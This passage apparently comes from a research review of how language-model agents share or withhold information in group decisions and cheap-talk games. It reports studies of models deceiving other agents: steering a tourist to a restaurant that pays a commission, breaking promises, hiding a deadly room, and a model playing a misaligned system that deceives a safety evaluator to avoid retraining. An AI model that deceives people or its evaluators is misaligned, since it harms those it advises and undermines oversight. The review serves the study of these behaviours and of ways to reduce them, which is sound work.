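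HiddenBench is a poor test of the first rule because its shared facts always mislead, so any method that drops them looks good. Qwen2.5-7B was right 91% of the time when its memory held only the private facts, about 70% when it held all the facts, and 6% when it held only the shared ones.

Imel and colleagues therefore wrote 60 decisions in which either kind of fact could be widely held. Each has twelve facts, of which five support the right option, three are decoys that favour a particular wrong option, and four are irrelevant. The decoys are true and relevant. For example, a supplier may have passed every safety inspection but taken nine days to answer urgent repair calls. All the facts together favour the right option, but the choice can reverse if the inspections are kept in memory and the slow repair response is dropped.

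The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy when the memory could hold about 60% of the text. The middle columns are for irrelevant facts that only one agent held.

| What the memory keeps | Supporting facts private, decoys shared | Supporting facts shared, decoys private | Average over all arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest facts first | 97% | 22% | 64% |
| Relevant facts first | 74% | 67% | 73% |
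| Random facts | 54% | 76% | 65% |
| All facts, no limit | 54% | 91% | 73% |

On average, keeping rare facts is no better than choosing at random, because it helps only when the rare facts happen to be the useful ones. Keeping relevant facts is safer, but it also keeps the decoys. In the classic hidden profile, even a perfect relevance filter did 23 to 31 percentage points worse than keeping the rarest facts.

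The unlimited memory contains the same twelve facts in both middle columns, yet accuracy differs by 37 points. Each line named the agents who had stated the fact, and the deciding model gave more weight to facts with more names. When Imel and colleagues removed the names, accuracy in the classic hidden profile rose by 13 to 24 points, reaching 97% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The experimenters had given the shared facts to everyone, so four names did not mean four independent observations. But removing the names is not always right. It lowered Qwen's accuracy by 11 points when the widely held facts were the useful ones, and in real teams several agents may have checked a fact independently.

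When agents discussed HiddenBench tasks freely, none of the memory rules made a detectable difference. Groups voted correctly only 24% to 32% of the time, and a model that read the complete transcript did worse than one that read nothing. Little evidence seems to have reached the memory. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's agents stated only 1.7% of their private facts in full, although this count relied on text matching and may have missed paraphrases.

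### Newer models argue for their own answer

In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on several tasks in which evidence was scattered among the agents. In each round, agents published a recommendation and could disclose one private fact. The researchers also asked them separately what answer they would give if nobody else could see it.

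The paper models a team that has almost settled on a wrong answer. An agent that privately disagrees states the majority's answer with probability c and then adopts it with probability a. If the agent speaks up instead, dissent leads others to reconsider, at a net rate γ towards the right answer. In each round, the small share of agents who believe the right answer is multiplied by

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

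The minority grows if this exceeds 1, which requires c < γ/(γ + a). With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, for example, a team can recover only if agents hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time.

As the model predicts, teams gained less from discussion the further they were above their own threshold, both on the paper's main task and on HiddenBench. On a third benchmark the relation was unclear. Agents hid dissent less when asked to answer honestly even if everyone else disagreed, and more when asked to value cohesion. But when Mansuri and colleagues forced agents to state their private answers, only GPT-4o-mini's teams clearly gained. Gemini 3.8 Flash and two other models already gave the same answers in private and in public, so something other than hidden opinions was limiting their teams.

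The models that reason before answering had a different problem. They tended to disclose evidence for their own choice and keep contrary evidence private. In the main task, five agents compare two candidates by counting favourable findings. In one version, everyone knows three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger, and each agent also holds one private finding for the weaker and two for the stronger. Each agent therefore counts 4 to 3 for the weaker candidate. If all five disclose the private finding that supports this choice, the count becomes 8 to 3 and the wrong choice looks certain. If each instead discloses a finding for the stronger candidate, the count becomes 7 to 4 in that candidate's favour after a single round.

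The reasoning models used decisive evidence well once they had it, but GPT-4o-mini shared more of it and gained more from discussion. Turning reasoning off also increased the gain from discussion. A developer may therefore want agents to report their evidence before they form an opinion, and reason about it afterwards.

Even the strongest recent models differ greatly in how they share information without detailed instructions. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tested pairs of agents whose tasks depended on each other. With one prompt, both GPT-6 Astra agents succeeded in 49 of 50 cases when they had a common memory store and in none when each had a private one. In a second implementation, the counts were 47 and 0. Claude Sonnet 5 pairs succeeded at most once in 50 cases even with the common store. The task was not a hidden profile, so GPT-6 Astra's success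 does not show that it would raise the right facts in an open discussion.

### Which repairs work?

Li and colleagues replaced free discussion with a short protocol. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two facts that matter to the decision and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. The prompt does not mention that agents hold different information.

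In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) used a controller that adapted to the conversation. Before each message, agents reported how likely they thought each option was. The controller then prompted one of them to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, supply a new fact or, if that agent had said little, share its most useful evidence. Different versions of the controller used simple rules, a trained network or a language model.

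A third approach changes only the prompt. Imel and colleagues told agents to state what they had observed before recommending anything, and measured how well a separate agent decided after reading the transcript.

| Repair | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short protocol, 18 tasks | GPT-4.1 | 3.7% | 80.0% |
| Short protocol, 18 tasks | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.3% | 72.7% |
| Short protocol, 18 tasks | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.3% | 74.3% |
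| Controller with simple rules | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43% | 100% |
| Controller with simple rules | Average of 12 models | 26% | 83% |
| Evidence-first prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 56% |
| Evidence-first prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 36% |

Only changes within a row are comparable, because the experiments used different procedures. The gain for Qwen2.5-7B could be due to chance, so the prompt alone is not a reliable fix. The two structured methods worked on many models, and separate teams developed them. In both, each agent is asked for specific contributions instead of deciding for itself whether to mention them.

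Some of their success may be specific to HiddenBench. The option that agents favour at first is always wrong there, so telling them to argue against the leading option helps even if they share nothing new. Babu and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation. Accuracy fell only modestly when they removed the challenges from their controller, and fell most when they removed the requests for quiet agents to contribute. But private facts always help in HiddenBench, and these requests could do harm in tasks where a few private facts are misleading and the discussion ends before agents share the rest.

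On a second benchmark, about planning group travel, the rule-based controller raised average accuracy from 50% to 65%, while the trained network reached only 51%. Agents with all the facts and no discussion scored 37%, so a large part of the difficulty was reasoning about the facts.

Developers can also train agents to share information. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) had agents choose the best option from a table of ratings, with each agent seeing only part of the table. For every set of ratings, a program can calculate the probability that an ideal reasoner would give to the right option. An agent is rewarded, in bits, for raising this probability for its teammates. A message that raises it from 1/4 to 1/2 for two teammates earns two bits, minus a small penalty for length. The agent gets no reward for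 repeating what everyone knows and is penalized for inventing a rating.

After this training, Qwen3-8B's score on HiddenBench rose from 64% to 75%, and its agents disclosed 74% of their private facts, up from 69%. All three trained models improved on each of seven tasks not used in training, including SILO-BENCH. However, the share of conversations in which an agent withheld useful information stayed at about 19% across the three models and the tasks examined.

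Before training, the same Qwen3-8B scored 15% in the fixed discussions run by Babu and colleagues and 64% in those run by Chen and colleagues. This 49-point difference is more than four times the gain from training, so a team's score on HiddenBench depends as much on the rules of the discussion as on the model.

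## Do language models report truthfully when their interests differ?

The agents in the hidden-profile tests left out useful facts even though they shared a goal. When a sender gains by misleading the receiver, cheap-talk theory predicts that the sender can convey only vague information or none. Language models in such games have behaved in many other ways, from revealing almost everything to leading other agents into danger.

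### The truth plus the bias

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight models play the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game, in which the sender wants the receiver's action to exceed the true state by a fixed bias. The prompt gave the bias, the payoff rule and the state to six decimal places, and asked for one short message. One version stated only the rules, another told the sender to maximise its own payoff, and a third told it that honesty was important. The experiment used the same 200 states for every model, at five levels of bias. With later additions, it produced 39,569 messages.

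The receiver was a statistical program, not a language model, and it learned from a sender's other messages how to estimate the state. The table shows the share of information about the state that the receiver could recover, with states and actions sorted into 20 equal bins. The averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its messages.

| Bias | Language models | Most informative equilibrium |
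|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 |

When the bias was positive, the models revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows. Their messages became less informative as the bias rose, but the drop was much smaller than in the theory or among the reinforcement learners that Condorelli and Furlan trained on the same game.

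Most senders added their bias to the state. In state 0.50 with a bias of 0.04, a sender that does this writes "0.54". At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of this sum. A receiver that knows the bias can subtract it and recover the exact state.

### Honesty, habit or failure to strategise?

This is hard to call honesty, because "0.54" is false as a statement about the state, and senders revealed about as much when prompted to be honest as when prompted to seek the highest payoff.

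It is not clearly a failure to strategise either. The prompts did not say whether the receiver knew the bias. The models may have assumed a credulous receiver, in which case adding the bias is the best strategy, or they may have just written the number that the prompt described as their goal. Each sender wrote one message per state and never saw a response, so the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

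Vagueness would not have helped the senders anyway. The program adapted to whatever code a sender used, so the sender could in effect commit to a code in advance. A sender who can do that loses less by revealing everything than by playing the equilibrium. Hasani Balyani and colleagues accept that their results don't show what the models would do if being vague helped the sender.

Some of the models could work out the equilibrium with help. When the prompt told them how many intervals the equilibrium has, Gemini 3.5 Flash named one of the correct intervals in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20% to 64%, and the four models without extended reasoning almost never did. The hint increased the sender's loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias.

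The models may have remembered the formula rather than derived it, since it is standard and probably in their training data. As a check, the researchers gave the models an interval count that was two too high, for which no equilibrium exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash still named the true intervals in 9% to 35% of its messages, so it was not just following the hint. GPT-5.5 did so in at most 2% of its messages.

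People also reveal more than the theory predicts. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite a 2006 laboratory study of the same game, in which Cai and Wang found that human senders revealed less as interests diverged, but still more than the most informative equilibrium allows. One explanation researchers have examined is that people think only a step or two ahead. A sender that thinks one step ahead of a credulous receiver would add its bias to the true number, as the models did. People may also dislike lying, but that would not explain why the models inflated their numbers.

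### A decoding error that hid the equilibrium

The researchers' original analysis did not detect the reasoning models' success with the hint. Their program took the first number in each message and fitted a straight line from these numbers to the states. This worked for messages such as "0.54", but after the hint senders also wrote "Interval 7" or ranges such as 0.51 to 0.74, and the program treated 7 and 0.51 as points on the same scale.

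At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact intervals of the seven-part equilibrium in 80% of its messages, but the program found only two intervals and an information share of 0.170. After the researchers wrote separate rules for values, ranges and labels, the program found six intervals and a share of 0.540, close to the equilibrium's 0.529. The researchers also found that their method for counting intervals penalised each extra interval so heavily that it could never find more than two.

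Neither error could be detected from the analysis itself, so the researchers also counted correct intervals directly from the text, without any fitted program. The percentages for the hint come from that count. Another version of the receiver, which converted messages into general-purpose language vectors, could not recover the numbers and made almost complete revelation look like babbling.

### A paid recommendation and a safety interview

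*Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (Pham, 2025) studies two games in which two language models talk to each other. The sender was GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Llama-3.3-70B, and the receiver was always from a different model family.

In the restaurant game, a consultant called Maya advises Alex, a tourist who wants authentic local food. Maya knows that one restaurant is authentic and that the other is less so but pays her a 20% commission. In one condition, the prompt told Maya to balance her business needs against her reputation. In the other, it told her to steer Alex to the restaurant that paid her, lying if necessary.

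Without the instruction to deceive, how often the models recommended the paying restaurant varied with the model and the setting. When Alex trusted Maya and both could see their earlier consultations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recommended it in 85% of consultations, and three of the four models did so in most. When Alex trusted Maya only partly, GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama recommended it in at most half. Senders that chose to mislead Alex succeeded 95% to 100% of the time. With the instruction, most models almost always succeeded, although GPT-4o did worse in some settings.

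The receivers had little chance of detecting the deception. Alex was told that he expected to book a restaurant Maya suggested, but he was not told about the commission and had no other source of information. There were also only 15 to 30 consultations per setting. The same restaurant was authentic every time, so the game does not show how much Maya's recommendations would have varied with the facts.

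In the other game, another model evaluates an AI system for safety. According to the prompt, training has left the system misaligned, and it is good at lying and values its own deployment above human welfare. The system gets 5 points if it confesses and the evaluator approves it for retraining, 15 if it deceives the evaluator and is approved, and −10 if the evaluator catches it. Even if confession guaranteed approval, deception would score higher on average if it succeeded more than 60% of the time.

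All four models chose deception in every run, whether or not the prompt told them to. The evaluators approved three of them every time, and Llama less often. But the prompt also told the models not to reveal whether they were confessing or deceiving until after the verdict, which made it hard to confess. The 100% deception rate therefore shows how well models play an assigned role, not how they would choose to behave.

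The evaluators' performance is more worrying, because their prompt warned them that the system might lie. But Pham describes no runs with well-behaved systems, so an evaluator that approved every system would have produced the same result.

### Promises that nobody enforces

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models keep promises about their own actions. Nine models played six classic games for three to five players. Each model's prompt listed what it and the other players had publicly announced, and the model then chose what to actually do. Breaking a promise carried no penalty. On average, the models broke 56.6% of their promises, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

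Who gains or loses from a broken promise depends on the game. In one game, a player that volunteers gets 0, and the others get 1 if anyone volunteers and −5 if nobody does. If two players have promised to volunteer, one can stay out and gain 1 without hurting anybody, as long as the other still volunteers. In another game, five players can each put up to five tokens in a pool, which the game multiplies by 1.5 and divides equally. A player that promises all five tokens but keeps them gains 3.5, while the other four lose 1.5 each.

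The table shows how often the models broke a promise when they had the opportunity, grouped by the effect of breaking it. The effects are calculated as if everyone else keeps their promises.

| Effect of breaking the promise | Opportunities taken |
|---|---|
| The player gains and the group does not lose | 72.9% |
| The player gains and the group loses | 38.4% |
| The player does not gain but the group does | 27.7% |
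| Neither gains | 19.3% |

So the models were about half as likely to take a profitable opportunity if it hurt the group. The first two rows also come from different games, so concern for others may not explain the whole difference.

The average of 56.6% is high partly because the researchers assigned the promises and covered every possible combination, including promises that no sensible player would make. Three of the games have two possible actions and three have six. If every promise is equally common, a model that ignored its promise would break it half the time in the first three games and five times out of six in the others, or 66.7% on average. GPT-5-mini matched this rate for every group size. Most of the other models broke their promises somewhat less often, although the prompt told them to maximise their payout.

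GPT-5.1 also rated the explanations for 20,428 broken promises. For most models, the majority of explanations barely acknowledged the promise or did not mention it. This is weak evidence that the models were unaware of breaking their promises, because the prompt asked for only a brief explanation.

Models also don't always do what they say they will do. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what agents in a simulated struggle for resources said they would do next with what they did. The statements were false 44% of the time when the rules did not permit lying and 65% of the time when they did. Most of the increase came from agents that announced an attack on one target and then attacked another. In some cases, the agents may have changed their plans after making the statement.

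### Why steadier play is not evidence of honesty

Messages can improve how agents play even if nobody checks that the messages are true. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small models of 7 to 9 billion parameters play 19,200 games of ten rounds each. There were four types of game, ranging from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by exploiting the other, to one in which cooperation is best for both. In half of the games, each agent sent a one-sentence message before every round. Agents switched actions between rounds 18.9% of the time with messages, compared with 63.8% without them.

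This measure doesn't account for what the agents said or which action they settled on. An agent that promised to cooperate and then betrayed its partner in every round would score as perfectly steady.

The improvement also came mostly from Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B. Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen's agents and 83.2% of Granite's switched in every round, often in step with their partners. Messages reduced switching by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 73 for Granite, but by only 15 for Gemma 2 9B and 8 for Falcon 3 7B. Messages increased switching in 5 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and all 5 had a social or team setting.

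Some of the effect did not depend on what the messages said. The researchers recalculated the models' choices after replacing the partner's latest message with unrelated text. For Falcon, the unrelated text reduced expected switching by 4.8 points, compared with 4.4 for the real message. For Qwen, the reductions were 7.4 and 12.9 points, respectively. But when the unrelated text was presented as the partner's message, it increased expected switching in all four models, so the models did react to who seemed to be speaking.

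Messages led both players to cooperate more often, by 26 to 30 percentage points depending on the game, and raised average payoffs. Truthful promises could have caused this, but the study did not compare what agents promised with what they did.

### Secrets among the newest models

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent evidence. Four agents choose among four rooms. Three contain food and one is a "death room". An agent scores 2 if it is alone with the food, 1 if it shares with one other agent, 0 if it shares with more, and −1 in the death room. One agent learns which room to avoid, and the others don't know that anyone has this information. The prompt tells all the agents to maximise their score and tells the informed agent that its knowledge is secret, but does not tell any agent to deceive.

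The informed agent was deceptive in 73% of 392 runs. The rate was 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, 90% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. More capable models from the same company were not more honest.

These figures use a broad definition of deception that includes silence. Grok 4.6 usually said nothing or went along with a plan that put another agent in the death room. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 usually proposed the death room to another agent. The judges classified the agent's behaviour in only one run as making a false statement about a room's safety or its own knowledge.

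The informed agent gained little from deception in this version of the game. It ended up alone with the food in 91% of runs, and the rate varied little with how it behaved. One reason is that the others often ignored honest warnings. When the informed agent named the death room, at least one agent still entered it in 81% of runs, compared with 95% when it did not name the room. Agents that questioned an honest warning entered the death room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for those that did not.

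Casey and colleagues then told all four agents that one of them knew which room was deadly, without saying who. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, for example from 90% to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5. It remained high for Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. Honest warnings also became far more effective. When the informed agent was honest, somebody entered the deadly room in 1 of 229 runs, down from 88% before.

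The researchers suggest that the other agents now asked who had the information, so the informed agent had to either tell them or lie outright. Most models told them, but the number of runs with outright false statements rose from 1 to 42. In 39 of these 42 runs the agent denied having the information, and Grok 4.6 accounted for 28 of the 42.

### Receivers that believe too much or too little

The agents in *Four Bridges* were too suspicious of honest warnings, but models in other experiments trusted bad advice too easily. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 24 tasks, which involved finding a safe download among dangerous websites, choosing the best offer while avoiding scams, and selecting a code change that fixes a security flaw. GPT-5 acted as an adviser that knew the right answer. Malicious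 advice lowered the models' success rate by an average of 40.6 percentage points, while helpful advice raised it by 19.9.

The models could often tell good advice from bad. Asked to rate the advised action from −1 to 1 before acting, they gave malicious advice an average of −0.47 and helpful advice 0.54. They still followed much of the bad advice. Adding a sentence to the prompt warning that advice might be manipulative recovered 18.1 points when the advice was malicious.

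A program that kept the advice separate from the agent's own reasoning recovered 36.4 points:

1. One query extracts the action that the adviser recommends.
2. A separate query, which does not see the adviser's argument, rates that action from −1 to 1.
3. A third query chooses an action without seeing any advice.
4. The program updates its trust in the adviser and follows the advice only if this trust exceeds the agent's usual success rate.

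The program starts with trust at 0.5 and raises it to 0.5 + v²/4 after a positive rating v. In a task with a single decision, an agent that usually succeeds 70% of the time therefore accepts advice that differs from its own choice only if it rates the advice at about 0.9 or higher. This threshold protects the agent from malicious advisers but makes it reject a lot of good advice. With a helpful adviser, the program lowered success by 17.2 points, almost as much as the advice had added.

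*Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) tested 40 configurations of openly available models on accusations from Werewolf, a game in which some players hide their true role. Models that trusted the accuser tended to accept the accusation without considering that it might be mistaken or deceptive. Models that did not trust the accuser still shifted their beliefs towards the accusation.

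People also misjudge how much to trust a message. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lore and Heydari, 2026) reviews experiments in which human receivers trusted messages too much even though they knew the sender's incentives, and others in which risk aversion or general distrust led them to trust too little.

The difference between the models' results is understandable. In the original *Four Bridges* game, a receiver had no reason to think anyone could know which room was deadly, so a warning might have looked like a trick to keep a room free. Robinson and colleagues introduced the adviser as a source of suggestions. Once the receivers knew somebody was informed, a warning became plausible.

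### Why the results differ

The table compares the conditions in the main experiments with language-model senders.

| Experiment | Goal in the prompt | Reward for misleading | What the receiver knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasani Balyani and colleagues | Payoff rule, with or without a request for honesty | None, because the receiver adapted | How the sender's messages related to the truth | Almost full revelation |
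| Pham, restaurants | Balance business and reputation | A commission | Nothing about the commission | Up to 85% misled |
| Pham, evaluation | Score points as a misaligned system | 15 points instead of 5 | That the system might lie | All deceived |
| Casey and colleagues, original game | Maximise score | Little in practice | Not that anyone was informed | 73% deceptive |
| Casey and colleagues, changed game | Maximise score | Not measured separately | That one agent was informed | Sharp fall in six of eight models |

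The rates do not show which models are more honest, because the experiments tested different models and defined deception differently. *Four Bridges* would have found almost no deception in its original version if it had counted only outright false statements, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues would have found a great deal if they had counted every number that differed from the state.

Comparisons within one experiment are more informative. The wording of the goal had almost no effect on the senders that added their bias, but permission to lie increased false statements in the resource game. Higher stakes for the victims had little effect in *Four Bridges*. Telling the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal lowered the rate substantially only for Claude Opus 5, from 100% to 76%. Telling the receivers that somebody was informed had a much larger effect.

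All of these are games, and a model may take lying less seriously in a game than in real work. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) comes closer to real work. It uses 112 customer-service cases in which an agent knows a customer is owed something the company would rather not provide. The test is designed to separate lies from ignorance, and lies prompted by the incentive alone from lies the agent was instructed to tell. Among 18 models, uninstructed deception varied substantially between model families and between types of service.

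Better reasoning does not seem to make models more truthful. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) had 18 models send messages about their intended moves in simple two-player games, and varied whether a false message would benefit the sender. According to Casey and colleagues, it found more misrepresentation in models that reason better.

Developers can make senders more honest. Fine-tuning on honest behaviour reduced deception in the customer-service test. In a separate version of *Four Bridges*, Qwen3.6-27B was deceptive in 86% of runs when it was the informed agent. Shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with honesty reduced that rate to 0%, and honesty training reduced it to 6%.

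Honesty put the informed agent at a disadvantage, because receivers were now more likely to believe its warnings and compete for the safe rooms. Its chance of having a room to itself fell from 80% to 27% with the strongest activation shift and to 37% with the training, although it also responded more slowly than its rivals. The model with shifted activations was more persuasive than the trained model. It wrote longer warnings, which 4% of receivers questioned, and nobody entered the death room. The trained model wrote one-line warnings, which 37% questioned, and somebody entered the death room in 22% of runs.
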